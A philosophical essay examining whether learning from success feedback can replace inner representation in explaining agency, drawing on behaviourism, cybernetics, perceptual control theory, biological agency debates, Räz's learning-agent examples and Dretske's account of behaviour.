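# Can Learning from Feedback Replace Representation in Explaining Agency?

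## What the two accounts claim

Agency is the capacity to act rather than merely have things happen to one. Two kinds of explanation of this capacity recur in philosophy, psychology and, more recently, AI research. According to the representational account, an agent has inner states that stand for its goals and circumstances, and these states produce its behaviour. According to the feedback account, a system is an agent because its behaviour has been shaped by the success or failure of its earlier behaviour, and nothing inside it need stand for anything. Behaviourist psychologists, early theorists of self-correcting machines, philosophers who deny that simple minds have contents and philosophers of machine learning have each defended some part of the feedback account, though few would accept all of it.

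The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* illustrates behaviourist explanation with a hungry rat in an experimental chamber. The rat happens to press a lever while a light is on, and food appears. After a number of such episodes, it presses often whenever the light comes on. The behaviourist describes this using only events that an onlooker could record. The light is a stimulus, the press is a response, the food is a reinforcement, and the run of episodes is the rat's learning history. On this account, the rat presses now because pressing in the light has been followed by food before. The psychologist Edward Thorndike thought that the food simply stamps in a bond between situation and response. As the psychologist Eliot Hearst puts it, animals on this theory come to feel like pressing rather than to "expect" anything.

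On the other description, which most people would give unprompted, the rat presses the lever because it expects food and wants it. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) turns this into two criteria. The behaviour must reflect knowledge of what the action leads to, and the animal must want the outcome at the moment of choice. A habit meets neither, because past reward established it and it persists whatever the outcome is now worth. Both descriptions fit ordinary lever presses equally well. Their predictions differ only when something changes, for instance when the food becomes unpleasant while the rat is away from the lever.

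Purposive action can fit the first description as well as the second. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill (2001) discusses a rat that presses for sugar solution and uses two philosophical characters to compare accounts of purposive action in general. The "Teleologist" appeals to function. On one version, pressing has the function of getting sugar because earlier presses got sugar and those successes explain why the rat presses now. The "Mentalist" appeals to the contents of the agent's states of mind, and Butterfill argues that this model requires an agent to be aware of its reasons as reasons, which rats probably are not. So a history of success might give behaviour a purpose and not just produce a reflex. But explaining purpose this way does not require giving up representation, since the Teleologist, as Butterfill draws the character, accepts that beliefs help to cause actions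 and can even use past success to say what a belief is about.

### Agency and goals

In philosophy, "agency" usually means the capacity for intentional action. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard theory, something you do is an intentional action if your desires, beliefs and intentions cause it in the right way. If you switch on the light because you want to see, that is an intentional action. If you also alert a burglar by doing so, that is still something you did, but not something you intended. If this theory defined agency as such, it would rule out the feedback account from the start, because philosophers normally take desires and beliefs to be representations. It would also exclude many animals. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that starting from human intentional action makes it hard to give a positive account of more elementary kinds.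 The usual response is to treat the standard theory as a theory of one important kind of agency and to allow simpler kinds as well. Agency here has that wider sense, in which the rat is an agent when it presses the lever but not when it slides off a wet shelf.

Goal-directed behaviour must also be defined carefully, because some definitions decide the question in advance. *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* (2014) requires that the agent select its behaviour using internal representations of the outcomes it desires, so accepting this definition means accepting the representational account. *Hierarchical Action Control* (2019) instead counts an action as goal-directed if it is demonstrably sensitive to changes in whether it causes its consequence and in what that consequence is worth. This is a test of behaviour, and it leaves open what passes and how. Butterfill's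 looser definition is enough to start with. It says that the agent has a goal which could lead to any of a range of actions, and which normally leads to whichever of them suits it best. A rat that pushes a lever with its nose when something blocks its paw is behaving in this way.

### Success feedback

Success feedback is information about how well an activity went that changes how the system acts later. The food that follows the press is an example. Such feedback provides rather little information. Course notes from the Gureckis Lab compare the feedback in reinforcement learning, where a machine learns from numerical rewards, to a grade, which shows a student how good the work was but not what the right answers were. Likewise, the rat can't learn from the food that another action would have brought twice as much.

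The oldest principle of this kind is the law of effect, according to which actions followed by good outcomes become more likely in the same situation. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) stated it in terms of satisfaction, which strengthens the connection between a situation and a response, and discomfort, which weakens it. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change. Delay makes learning harder because the feedback must be linked to the act that produced it. Thorndike imagined four boxes in which turning a button lets a cat out after one, five, fifty or five hundred seconds. The cat would learn fastest in the first box and almost certainly never learn in the last.

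Thorndike's law of effect would be empty if "satisfaction" meant "whatever strengthens a response". Thorndike saw this and defined a satisfying state as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain and preserve. This definition gives the law content, but it already describes a creature that seeks some things and shuns others, which looks a lot like the goal-directedness that the feedback account is meant to explain. Thorndike suggested, only as a provisional hypothesis, that neurones keep the connections that favour their own life processes. Anyone who explains goals in terms of success also needs to explain what makes an outcome a success.

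"Feedback" also has a different use. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, describes a way of catching a ball without calculating where it will land. The fielder runs so that the ball appears to move at constant velocity, and adjusts whenever it seems to speed up or slow down. This is feedback control, the correction of present behaviour by the gap between a current state and a target state, and the cyberneticians of the 1940s built a theory of purpose on it. It doesn't require learning, since a fielder could make the thousandth catch exactly as they made the first. Success feedback occurs when a dropped ball makes the fielder run differently the next time. The same signal might serve both purposes, as feedback control if it alters the movement under way and as success feedback if it alters how the system will respond in future. If catching a ball takes no representation, that counts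 against the representational account, but it doesn't support the claim that learning is the source of agency.

### Learning in general

Learning from success is only part of learning, by any definition. Barron, Hebets and colleagues collected definitions from psychology, neuroscience, behavioural ecology and machine learning in *Embracing multiple definitions of learning* (2015). They found that the definitions differ greatly, largely because researchers in different fields test for learning in different ways.

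Most textbooks define learning as a change in behaviour due to experience. *What is learning?* (De Houwer, Barnes-Holmes and Moors, 2013) describes the standard objections to this definition. An animal that jumps at an unexpected bang fits the definition, yet nobody wants to call the jump learning. And a rat that wanders through a maze with no food in it may show no change in behaviour at the time, but later find food there faster. Many psychologists have therefore defined learning as a change inside the organism. Michael Domjan's textbook, for example, defines it as an enduring change in the mechanisms of behaviour. This allows for the rat's learning, but researchers often do not know what changes in the organism or how to detect it, so they go back to observing behaviour, which on this view is an unreliable sign of learning.

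De Houwer and colleagues propose instead that learning is change in behaviour that results from regularities in the environment. A regularity is anything more than a single stimulus or behaviour at a single moment, and the animal's own behaviour counts as part of the environment. This definition excludes the bang. The maze still counts as learning because a cause in this "functional" sense need not be present just before its effect, although nobody can say that learning has taken place until the behaviour has changed. The definition also makes claims of learning testable. For example, newborn babies close their hand when something touches the palm, and later lose this reflex. The loss is learning if repeated touching caused it, but not if the brain simply matured. In principle, researchers could test this by varying the amount of touching.

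De Houwer and Sean Hughes have since extended the idea to genes, machines and groups. De Houwer calls the extended definition "mechanism-free" in the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research*. The extension answers one worry about behavioural definitions that Burgos (2018) raised in *Is a Nervous System Necessary for Learning?*, which is that they tend to be restricted to living things.

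Learning from success feedback is narrower than learning under any of these definitions. De Houwer and colleagues sort learning by the regularity that causes it. A baby's reflex may fade because the baby is touched repeatedly, a dog may salivate at a light because food has regularly come with it, and a rat may press a lever because food has followed its presses. Only the lever case involves the results of the animal's own activity, and even there, De Houwer and colleagues don't require that the learned change improve anything or that the stimulus after the behaviour measure how well it went. The two older definitions are wider still. If learning is lasting change inside the organism, the baby, the dog and the rat in the empty maze can all count as learners, though none of them has succeeded or failed at anything. Machine learning isn't always learning from success either. On Tom Mitchell's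 1997 definition, which Barron and colleagues include in their survey, a program learns if its performance at a task improves with experience. A program that improves by studying correct answers meets this definition without getting feedback on anything it did.

Thorndike would have disagreed with some of this, since he argued that the law of effect, together with a law of exercise (roughly, that repetition strengthens a response), accounts for all learning. The feedback account is narrower and concerns only what makes behaviour goal-directed. It could still be true if animals learn many other things in other ways, as long as those ways are not what gives them goals.

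### Representation

A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. Martínez distinguishes a representation's content, which is what it is about, from its vehicle, which is the physical thing that carries the content. If a pattern of firing in the rat's brain represents that pressing brings food, the firing is the vehicle and *pressing brings food* is the content. A sentence in the experimenter's notebook could have the same content, with ink as its vehicle. A representation misrepresents if it is wrong about what it stands for. For example, a scrub jay, a bird that hides food, might be misled about where the food is.

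Contents also come in two sorts. The rat's expectations have indicative content, meaning they are supposed to match how things are, while its wants have imperative content, meaning they are supposed to get the rat to bring something about. A want cannot be false, but Martínez allows that imperative representations can go wrong in another way, like a command that one ought not to obey.

If the experimenter disconnects the lever overnight, the rat presses it in the morning and gets nothing. On the representational account, the rat has made a mistake, because one of its states has the content that pressing brings food, which is now false. On the feedback account, a behavior that used to bring food no longer does, so the press fails without anything in the rat being false. Much of the dispute is about whether the feedback account leaves out something real about the rat.

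Both sides can agree that the rewarded presses changed something inside the rat. Even the behaviourist B. F. Skinner said that the organism is not empty. But a trace is not necessarily a representation. The rings in a tree stump correspond to the tree's age, and a forester can use them to work it out, but, as Martínez notes, nothing in the tree reads the rings. Many theorists hold that a representation needs a consumer, some part of the system that uses it. A strengthened connection in the rat's brain might be like the rings, or something in the rat might use it as information about food.

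Psychologists have shifted between the two accounts. Thorndike's theory of bonds did not include expectations, and Skinner based a whole science of behaviour on the history of reinforcement. Edward Tolman, also a behaviourist, disagreed, arguing from maze experiments that rats form a map of their surroundings. Cognitive science, which matured roughly between 1960 and 1985, made inner representation respectable again. Noam Chomsky had helped by arguing against Skinner in 1959 that young children come to speak and understand far more than anyone has rewarded them for.

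### What "replace" could mean

The claim that learning from feedback can replace representation might mean that the systems in question have no representations inside them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the view that some non-human agents lack representational states, the view that much skilled human action needs none, and the radical view that no agency needs any. Bacteria may be enough to support the first view. The radical view has to explain how people make plans for next year or reason about things that never happened, and it is hard to see how they do that without representing anything. Experiments bear directly on whether a system has representations. For example, good evidence that a rat uses an inner map is evidence against the claim that the rat has no representations.

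The same evidence is much weaker against the view that representations exist but agency should not be defined by them. Birds have feathers, but a definition of flight need not mention feathers. A system that learns from success but is plainly not an agent would be a counterexample to this view, as would an agent that has never learned from success. Philosophers who tie agency to learning from success, such as Fred Dretske, Tim Räz and Patrick Butlin, can accept that agents represent things, and Dretske certainly did.

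Skinner made a different claim. In a 1953 passage, reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Science and Human Behavior, Chapter 3* extract, he allows that inner states may exist but objects that they are "not relevant in a functional analysis". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reasoned that the environment acts on the nervous system, which produces behaviour. If each step is lawful, the environment and behaviour are lawfully related, so one can predict and study behaviour without studying the nervous system. This argument is valid, but it assumes that the investigator knows the relevant history, and knows it in the right terms. Critics reply that a history of reward for pointing at ice cream has no effect on a person who does not see that the thing in front of them is ice cream. Even if Skinner was right, being able to leave out a step in a causal process does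 not show that the step is missing or that it involves no representations. De Houwer and colleagues, who admire Skinner, conclude more sympathetically that studying the environment shows when learning happens, while theories of mental representation are attempts to explain how.

Egan takes an intermediate position in *Content is pragmatic*, arguing that representational content is a heuristic and is not, strictly speaking, necessary for explanation in cognitive science. According to Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Egan's 2025 book combines this view with realism about vehicles. On this combined view, the firing in the rat's brain is real and helps cause its behavior, but saying that the firing is about food is a gloss that scientists find useful. Skinner would have left both the firing and its content out of the explanation. If Egan is right, finding a map-like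 structure in a rat or a neural network establishes that there is a vehicle but does not settle the argument about content.

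## Purpose as feedback control

If a system can have a goal without representing it, something else must distinguish that goal from outcomes that merely happen. The founders of cybernetics, the study of self-correcting systems, thought that error correction could do this. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a goal. They defined a goal as an end state in which the behaving object has reached "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. They reserved "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. A generation earlier, Perry, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, had defined purpose by an action's agreement with the agent's expectation. Rosenblueth and colleagues left out expectations because they considered only an object's inputs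 and outputs.

A thermostat is the simplest example. Suppose the room is at 10 degrees and someone sets the dial to 25. The device compares the sensor's reading of 10 with 25, and the difference switches the heating on. As the room warms, the difference shrinks, and at 25 degrees the heating goes off. If somebody then opens a window, the temperature drops and the heating comes back on. The thermostat's only information is the temperature at its sensor, which depends on the window, the weather and its own heating, so it has no separate information about the window.

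Rosenblueth and colleagues give the example of a target-seeking torpedo. A simple version would chase a lit ship using a light sensor on each side of its nose. More light on the left means the torpedo is pointing too far to the right, so the rudder turns it left until the two readings match. When the ship changes course, the readings differ and the torpedo turns again. If it turns too sharply, it overshoots, gets a stronger signal from the other side, overshoots further the other way, and eventually misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues found this strikingly similar to what happens in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The researchers suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback.

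Not every machine has a purpose on this view. A clock is useful, but its hands have no final position to reach. A snake's strike counts as purposeful, although it is too quick for any signal from the frog to alter it. This is in slight tension with Rosenblueth and colleagues' claim that reaching a goal requires signals from the goal at some time. Presumably the snake gets them while taking aim.

As with the fielder's catch, none of this requires learning. So if feedback control is enough for purpose, learning from success can't be what makes behaviour goal-directed in general. But feedback control might still help the feedback account by providing a definition of success. An activity would succeed to the extent that it closed the gap between the present state and the target.

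### Controlling perception

In the 1970s William Powers developed the idea into what is now called perceptual control theory, which Yin (2013) defends in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*. It starts from a problem Nikolai Bernstein raised in 1935. The same nerve signals do not produce the same movement twice, because the wind, the slope of the ground and the stiffness of a door handle also affect it. If you could record the nerve signals that took you home yesterday and replay them today, you wouldn't get home. Many researchers suppose that the brain predicts these disturbances and calculates the forces needed to overcome them. Yin thinks this is hopeless and unnecessary. The organism only has to keep some perceived input at a reference value, by varying its output until any difference between the two disappears. For example, a driver in a gusty wind keeps the view of the lane steady by turning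 the wheel as much as that takes.

On this theory, an organism controls its perceptions, and its movements vary as needed. Yin uses this to explain why psychologists have had such trouble finding laws that connect stimulus with response. In a house with a good thermostat, the temperature hardly changes while fuel use rises and falls with the weather, so nobody could find a function from temperature to fuel use. Yin concludes that explanation by prior causes is always wrong for control systems, which seems too strong. The temperature still works the switch, and the heater still warms the room. The example shows that one can't understand the loop from its input and output alone.

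Yin also criticizes the cyberneticians, saying that they did not understand how control systems operate. The relevant difference between the two theories is where they locate the goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues speak of signals from the goal, as if it were out in the world like the ship. But a thermostat set to 25 degrees receives its signal from the room at its current temperature, not from the target, which is in the device.

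### Too many goals, or none

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, thought that the 1943 definitions were too broad. They count any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, so a still object "behaves" whenever things move around it. Taylor also noted that the 1943 essay never defines "correlation". In the ordinary sense, two things are correlated if they have some mutual relationship, and almost everything ends up related to something. A stone that rolls into a ditch, for example, reaches a final position that is correlated with the ditch.

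Rosenblueth and colleagues can exclude the stone because they require purposeful behaviour to be active, meaning that the object itself supplies the energy. But for the same reason they class a bird's soaring flight as passive, and a hawk that soars in search of prey surely has a purpose. Later defenders of the approach, such as R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel, relied on different conditions. In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby (2024) explains that, on their view, a system is goal-directed if it can reach an outcome from various starting points or by various routes, and if it compensates for disturbances. A hawk meets these conditions because it can reach its prey from anywhere in the field and changes course when the prey does. But a marble in a bowl seems to meet them too, since it rolls to the bottom from any side and rolls back if you push it. Nagel added a condition to exclude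 such cases, which Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, finds somewhat obscure.

The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a different problem in 1963, about goals that a system never reaches. Suppose a cat crouches at a mousehole, waiting for a mouse, but there is no mouse. The cat's goal can't be a relation to a mouse, and no signals from a mouse are correcting its behaviour. Dropping the requirement that the behaviour ever reach its goal would leave too many possible goals. As Scheffler pointed out, the cat would crouch in the same way if it were waiting for a bird. Saying that the cat intends to catch a mouse would explain its purpose using another purposive notion, and on most views intending something involves representing it.

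Tugby considers the reply that the cat's goal depends on what it would have done. If a mouse had come out, the cat would have chased it. This is an improvement, but the cat would probably have chased a bird too. Some systems also would not do what their goal requires. For example, a heat-seeking missile with a fault that burns out its guidance as soon as it detects an engine would not pursue the engine, though that still seems to be its purpose. We could say that it would have pursued the engine if nothing had stopped it from pursuing its goal, but this defines a goal in terms of goals. Tugby finds that the obvious versions of the reply face counterexamples or become circular or trivial, and therefore explores the view that goal-directedness is a real property of some systems that can't be reduced to anything simpler.

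### Does a reference value supply the goal?

Perceptual control theory answers Scheffler by treating the target as a value inside the system, so no mouse need exist. A thermostat set to 25 degrees in a house with a broken boiler still has 25 as its target, even if the room never gets there. One can discover a system's target by disturbing one quantity at a time and seeing which one the system keeps steady. Okasha discusses Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water over the day. Varying artificial lights can show that the plankton are keeping the light around them roughly constant. Wright thought they benefit from a steady supply of oxygen rather than from the constant light itself, and Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be escape from predators.

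This works as long as the goal is something the system senses. The torpedo in the example keeps two light readings matched, and it could do that with a lamp on a raft as well as with a ship. Blowing up the raft is a failure only if the torpedo's goal is to hit the ship, and the reference value doesn't specify that goal. The same problem arises for the cat if it controls how things look and sound, since a good enough toy would look and sound right.

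A more serious worry for the feedback account is that a reference value may already be a representation. Yin calls the set temperature "a representation of a future state". It might have imperative content, as a want does, though it can't be false because it doesn't describe the room. It has a vehicle, perhaps a voltage, and a consumer, the part that compares it with the sensor's reading. If all goals were like this, the feedback account would have explained them by accepting much of the representational account.

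One could reply that the voltage is only a cause, and that the "25" on the dial is for our benefit. Some feedback systems also have no separate reference signal. A toilet cistern refills to the same level after every flush because a float rises with the water and shuts the valve. No part of it compares the level with a stored value, and the length of the float arm determines where the water stops. The cistern contains no good candidate for a representation of the goal, but there is also little reason to call that level a goal rather than just the place where the water stops, and the cistern begins to look like the marble in the bowl. To say that the water has stopped at the *wrong* level, we need a standard set by something besides the mechanism. A plumber could set one for the cistern, but no one plays that role for an animal.

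Yin regards the main difference between organisms and existing machines as the source of their reference signals: a thermostat's is set by its user, whereas an organism's are its own. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, extends this objection to the whole cybernetic tradition. In Nahas's view, a machine's purpose comes from the people who make or use it, so it presupposes agents and cannot explain them. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, also hold that any agency a machine appears to have reflects that of its builders. But a builder's intentions do not always determine what a machine is steering towards. Tugby cites a later remark by Rosenblueth and Wiener that a weapon might be organised to kill innocent people, whatever its designer intended. So although the designer explains why the weapon exists, we still have to examine how it works to find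 out what it is steering towards.

### The circularity problem

According to the feedback account, the rat has goals because it has learned from success and failure. But if success means getting what it was after, the rat must have had a goal before it learned anything, so its goals can't have come from learning. If success means whatever makes a response more likely, the account avoids this circularity but is empty, as Thorndike saw. Defining success as a smaller gap between input and reference value still leaves the origin of the reference value unexplained.

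In *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, von Glasersfeld (1990) observes that past experience, not some future event, guides us when we look for our car keys. This answers the old worry that purposes require the future to cause the present. But appealing to the past is not enough by itself, because past searches can teach us where to look only if finding the keys counted as success.

Natural selection gives a standard of success that does not presuppose any purpose. Animals that sought food left more descendants than animals that did not, and nothing had to want this to happen. A rat can then learn to press a lever because its ancestors evolved to treat food as rewarding. This avoids the circularity, but it means that the rat's basic goals come from selection and learning can only add to them. An animal's evolutionary history and its control system can also imply different goals. *Biological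 agency* (DiFrisco and Gawne, 2025) mentions insects that lay their eggs on panes of glass and car bonnets, apparently mistaking them for water. Such an insect has failed if its evolutionary history sets the goal, but has succeeded if the goal is to reach the kind of surface that its senses steer it towards.

Another possibility is that living things have goals because they have to keep themselves going. Unlike a rock, an organism falls apart unless its parts keep renewing one another. The heart ought to pump because the liver, the lungs and the other organs depend on it now, whatever happened to the organism's ancestors. But organisms also do things that are bad for them. Male antechinuses, small marsupials that DiFrisco and Gawne discuss, mate so frantically in the breeding season that they die soon afterwards, while males that researchers keep from mating live longer. The mating looks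 clearly goal-directed, even though it does not help maintain the male.

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, try to avoid this by asking what an animal maintains besides its body. A habit strengthens itself each time the animal acts on it. One habit alone is more like a parasite than a subject, they say, but a web of habits that depend on one another amounts to an identity, which actions can support or undermine. Goals belong to this web. They act like attractors, the states a system tends towards, as a marble tends towards the bottom of a bowl, but they can't simply be attractors, because then wherever the animal ended up would be its goal. It could never fail, and its ultimate goal would be to die, since every animal does.

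So Barandiaran and Rama add conditions on the whole course of an action:

- Initiation: the behaviour must start to take shape in relation to the goal. If you come across a 50-euro note in the street, you were not walking there in order to find it, though you do bend down in order to pick it up.
- Modulation: the agent must be able to compensate for disturbances, or to find another way if something blocks the first.
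- Termination: success must let the agent move on to something else, and failure must make a difference. The agent tries again, adjusts, tries other means or gives up in favour of another goal.

In their example, a guest at a party wants a ginger ale. The guest checks the fridge and the pantry, tries a shop that doesn't have the right brand, finds it at a café, and then looks for a glass. A washing machine stuck on one programme doesn't adjust its behaviour in this way. Most of the guest's responses need not occur, as long as they would if things went differently.

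Barandiaran and Rama test the conditions on a mistake that babies make at around 8 to 12 months. An experimenter hides a toy at place A several times, and the baby finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it at B while the baby watches, and after a few seconds the baby reaches for A. More successes at A make the mistake more likely. This is roughly what the law of effect predicts, but that law alone gives no reason to call the reach a mistake, since the baby is repeating what worked. Barandiaran and Rama can call it an error because reaching for A was a means of getting the toy and no longer serves that goal. Some evidence suggests that the error comes from a habit of movement. Babies do better if they stand up for the B trials, and they make no robust error when they only have to look. But the looking result would also be expected if babies registered where the toy was and reached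 for the wrong place anyway.

This account probably does not escape the circle. Its conditions help to identify goal-directed behaviour, but they depend on what the agent would do, so they face the problems that Tugby finds in such definitions. Barandiaran and Rama also require "some understanding of its successful completion" for an action to count as teleological, which is close to what we wanted to explain. They are neutral about representation. They hold that an agent must somehow be prepared for both success and failure throughout the action, and they allow that behaviourists may call this preparedness a disposition and cognitivists a representation. They do not treat learning as the source of purpose either, since adjusting one's aim after a bad throw at a dartboard is only one way failure can make a difference.

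### Does "agency" add anything?

DiFrisco and Gawne argue in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology* that biologists should do without the notion of agency for most organisms. Their main opponents are Sonia Sultan, Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh, who attribute agency to all living things. In DiFrisco and Gawne's view, some animals, perhaps very few, have goals because they represent them. In all other cases, apparent goal-directedness is adaptation. Selection explains the adaptation, and feedback mechanisms explain how it works from moment to moment. For example, a wound heals because signalling molecules regulate clotting, inflammation and the growth of new tissue. Adding that the organism has the goal of healing doesn't help us predict when healing will fail. The bacterium *E. coli* switches from digesting glucose to digesting lactose when glucose is short. If this switch counts as a choice,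 it is hard to deny that a heated liquid also makes a choice when it switches between patterns of flow.

Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, replies that they have mistaken a phenomenon for a rival explanation. Photosynthesis consists only of light absorption and chemical reactions, yet nobody concludes that biologists should stop talking about it. Selection explains why foxes chase hares, but not why a particular hare turned left or why a hungry fox sometimes doesn't give chase. Ball holds that evolution gives organisms goals, and that a theory of agency would explain how organisms prioritize and pursue these goals. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), Sultan answers that agency in this sense is a physical outcome of natural processes and involves no conscious desire or intention.

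Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, proposes that a scientifically respectable notion of agency must give agency a place in the causal order and be indispensable to explanations. Ball's comparison with photosynthesis is a good answer to anyone who thinks agency has to be more than mechanisms. It does much less to show that biologists need the notion, and Quanta Magazine concedes that no proper theory of agency exists yet.

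The critique is less convincing about learned goals. DiFrisco and Gawne say that investigators can establish goals unrelated to fitness only in subjects who can report their mental states. But psychologists test a rat's goals by changing how much it values the food it gets for pressing a lever, then seeing whether it still presses. Selection never favoured lever pressing. It gave rats a liking for food and an ability to learn, and whether a rat presses a lever for food depends on its own experience. DiFrisco and Gawne could count learning among the feedback mechanisms that selection has produced, but this mechanism would then give individual animals purposes that their ancestors never had.

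## Agency as learning from success

If learning can give a rat purposes that its ancestors never had, perhaps it is also what makes the rat an agent. Three philosophers have defended versions of this idea: Fred Dretske, mainly in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, and Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*. None of them accepts the whole of the feedback account, which has roughly these premises:

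1. An agent controls what it does. Räz assumes this. Dretske holds a stronger version, on which thought must control the behaviour.
2. The control must be the agent's own and not, for example, its designer's. This is Räz's premise, though Butlin has some sympathy with it.
3. A system acquires control of its own only by learning. Räz argues for this. Dretske and Butlin also make learning necessary for agency, but not because of ownership.
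4. The learning must take account of what an output leads to later, and not just of whether it was the right response at the time. Butlin adds this.
5. Learning of this kind gives goals to the whole system. This is also Butlin's.
6. None of this requires the system to represent anything. Skinner came close to saying so. Dretske rejects it, and neither Räz nor Butlin argues for it.

### Control and ownership

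For Räz, an agent needn't have explicit intentions, or even reasons, but it must own the mechanism that produces its behaviour. Räz says we are born without owning such a mechanism and acquire one by acting on the world and noticing what happens. Since agency requires control, and control requires ownership, Räz concludes that agency requires learning, but does not claim that everything that learns is an agent.

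The weakest step is the one from ownership to learning. Even if people come to own their mechanisms by learning, other systems might come to own theirs differently. *Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024), for instance, connects control with hierarchical structure, and a system could presumably have the right structure whatever its history. Räz supports the step by comparing simple machines, on the grounds that it is easiest to judge whether a system has control when someone else clearly has it instead.

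### The invasion game

*Projective simulation for artificial intelligence* (Briegel and De las Cuevas, 2011) presents the main machine, the projective simulation model, which is a learning agent with a memory. The model is a network of nodes. An input excites one node, which excites another at random, and so on until the excitation reaches an output. Each connection has a weight, and heavier connections are more likely to carry the excitation.

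In the invasion game, the model is a defender guarding a row of doors. An attacker stands at one door facing the defender, shows an arrow, disappears, and reappears at the next door to the left or right. The defender blocks the attack by moving to the same door. The attacker always goes where the arrow points, but the defender starts with no information about what the arrows mean.

All the weights start at 1, so whichever arrow appears, the defender is equally likely to go left or right. Each successful block adds 1 to the weight of the connection the defender just used, and a failure adds nothing. The probability of a move is the weight of its connection divided by the total weight of the connections from the arrow shown. So after eight successful moves to the right in response to the right arrow, the weights from that arrow are 9 and 1, and the defender will go right with probability 0.9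 when it appears again. If the model includes forgetting, every weight also loses a fixed fraction of its excess over 1 in each round. If the fraction is a fiftieth, a weight of 9 loses 0.16.

Forgetting makes the defender less accurate but helps it adapt faster when the arrows change meaning. Briegel and De las Cuevas reversed the meaning of the arrows after 250 rounds and averaged the results of 1,000 simulated defenders. In one version that Räz discusses, the success rate fell from over 90% to under 10%, far worse than guessing, and then returned to its earlier level. Defenders that forgot more never reached as high a success rate, but they recovered sooner.

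In Räz's view, the defender's first move is not an action, because the designers chose the network and the starting probabilities, and a random generator picked the move. After training, the probabilities are neither random nor the designers' choice, and Räz treats them as the model's own very simple "reasons". Räz compares the defender with two machines that can't learn. One has fixed connections from each arrow to the correct move and plays perfectly from the start. The other always moves at random and blocks half the attacks. Räz thinks neither is even a candidate for agency, whereas the trained defender has a rudimentary form of it.

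A harder case is a machine that repeats a move if it worked last time and switches if it didn't. This machine handles the reversal very well, and its behavior depends on its past. Räz still denies that it is an agent, because its designers have settled how it will respond to every possible history, as if they had given it a huge lookup table. But the designers also settled the defender's learning rule, which fixes the defender's probabilities exactly for any given history of arrows, moves and rewards. So the difference seems to be one of degree, perhaps in how much the designers had to foresee. Räz admits that the basic model does not determine its own learning rule and structure, and suggests letting later versions determine more of them.

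Räz then turns to a maze of 6 by 9 squares, where the model gets a reward only when it reaches a star. Each connection that the model uses starts to "glow", and the glow fades with time. The reward strengthens connections in proportion to their remaining glow, so the most recent moves benefit most. With training, the average route shrinks from several hundred steps to about 15, close to the minimum of 14. A designer could instead store the best route through every maze in a table, but the number of possible mazes doubles with each square that might contain a wall, so the table soon becomes too large to build. This is a good practical reason to build a machine that learns, but it does less to show that learning makes the control the machine's own, since a designer with unlimited memory could build a table that worked just as well.

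Another of Räz's cases shows that a change in the weights isn't enough for agency. The arrows now point in four directions, and each has a colour that appears only once. The basic model treats every arrow as new. When it happens to guess right, the reward strengthens a connection that it will never use again, so its moves remain random. Räz says that this model never acts, while a version that can group the arrows by direction does. An agent's past successes must therefore affect what it does now.

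Räz says that the model contains no representation of reasons or intentions, but its designers call its memory a representation of the environment. They consider this representation essential because it lets the agent try out actions internally before taking one. Both claims could be true, since something can represent arrows without representing reasons. If they are, the model is a poor example of agency without representation.

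The designers' description may be too generous to the basic defender, which has only a node for each arrow and a node for each move, but it fits the more elaborate versions better. In one, each connection has a tag that records whether it last led to a reward. If the defender picks a move without a good tag, it picks again before moving. If it has already found the right move but would pick it only half the time on a single try, a second try raises its success rate to 75%. *On machine creativity and the notion of free will* (2011) describes a version that also creates episodes that never happened, which can then guide what it does. It is hard to explain how such an episode could guide a machine's behaviour without saying what the episode is about.

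### Dretske's conditions

Dretske's theory starts from representation rather than trying to avoid it. In Butlin's summary, a system's output is an action only if an internal state causes it by a route that meets three conditions:

- States of that type correlate with some feature of the environment.
- The system learns to produce outputs of that type when it is in such a state.
- It learns this partly because the states correlate with that feature.

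Suppose a bird is exploring a field with red pellets in it. Its visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. The bird pecks at some pellets, finds them good to eat, and comes to peck whenever it is in that state. If the state had occurred whether or not pellets were nearby, pecking would seldom have got the bird any food, and it would not have learned to peck in that state. So the correlation between the state and the pellets helps to explain why the state now causes pecking.

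Dretske says that the state has now acquired the function of indicating red pellets, and therefore represents them. In a modest sense, the bird believes that there is a red pellet in front of it. Stich uses the example of a rat that learns to press a bar when a light is on, and calls the state that indicates the light a belief "or at least a proto-belief". *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig, 1993) reports that Dretske identifies a basic desire for something with that thing's tendency to strengthen the connections that led to it. Philosophers dispute whether recruiting a state through learning can give it content, but Dretske clearly intended learning to explain representation, not to replace it.

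Dretske also distinguishes two kinds of cause. Ludwig's example is a thermostat that turns on the heater when the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause. The thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine because somebody wired it that way, and this is the structuring cause. In the bird's case, the sight of a pellet triggers the peck, and the earlier meals explain why that sight triggers pecking rather than, say, flight. Dretske thinks we are looking for structuring causes when we explain an agent's behavior by its reasons.

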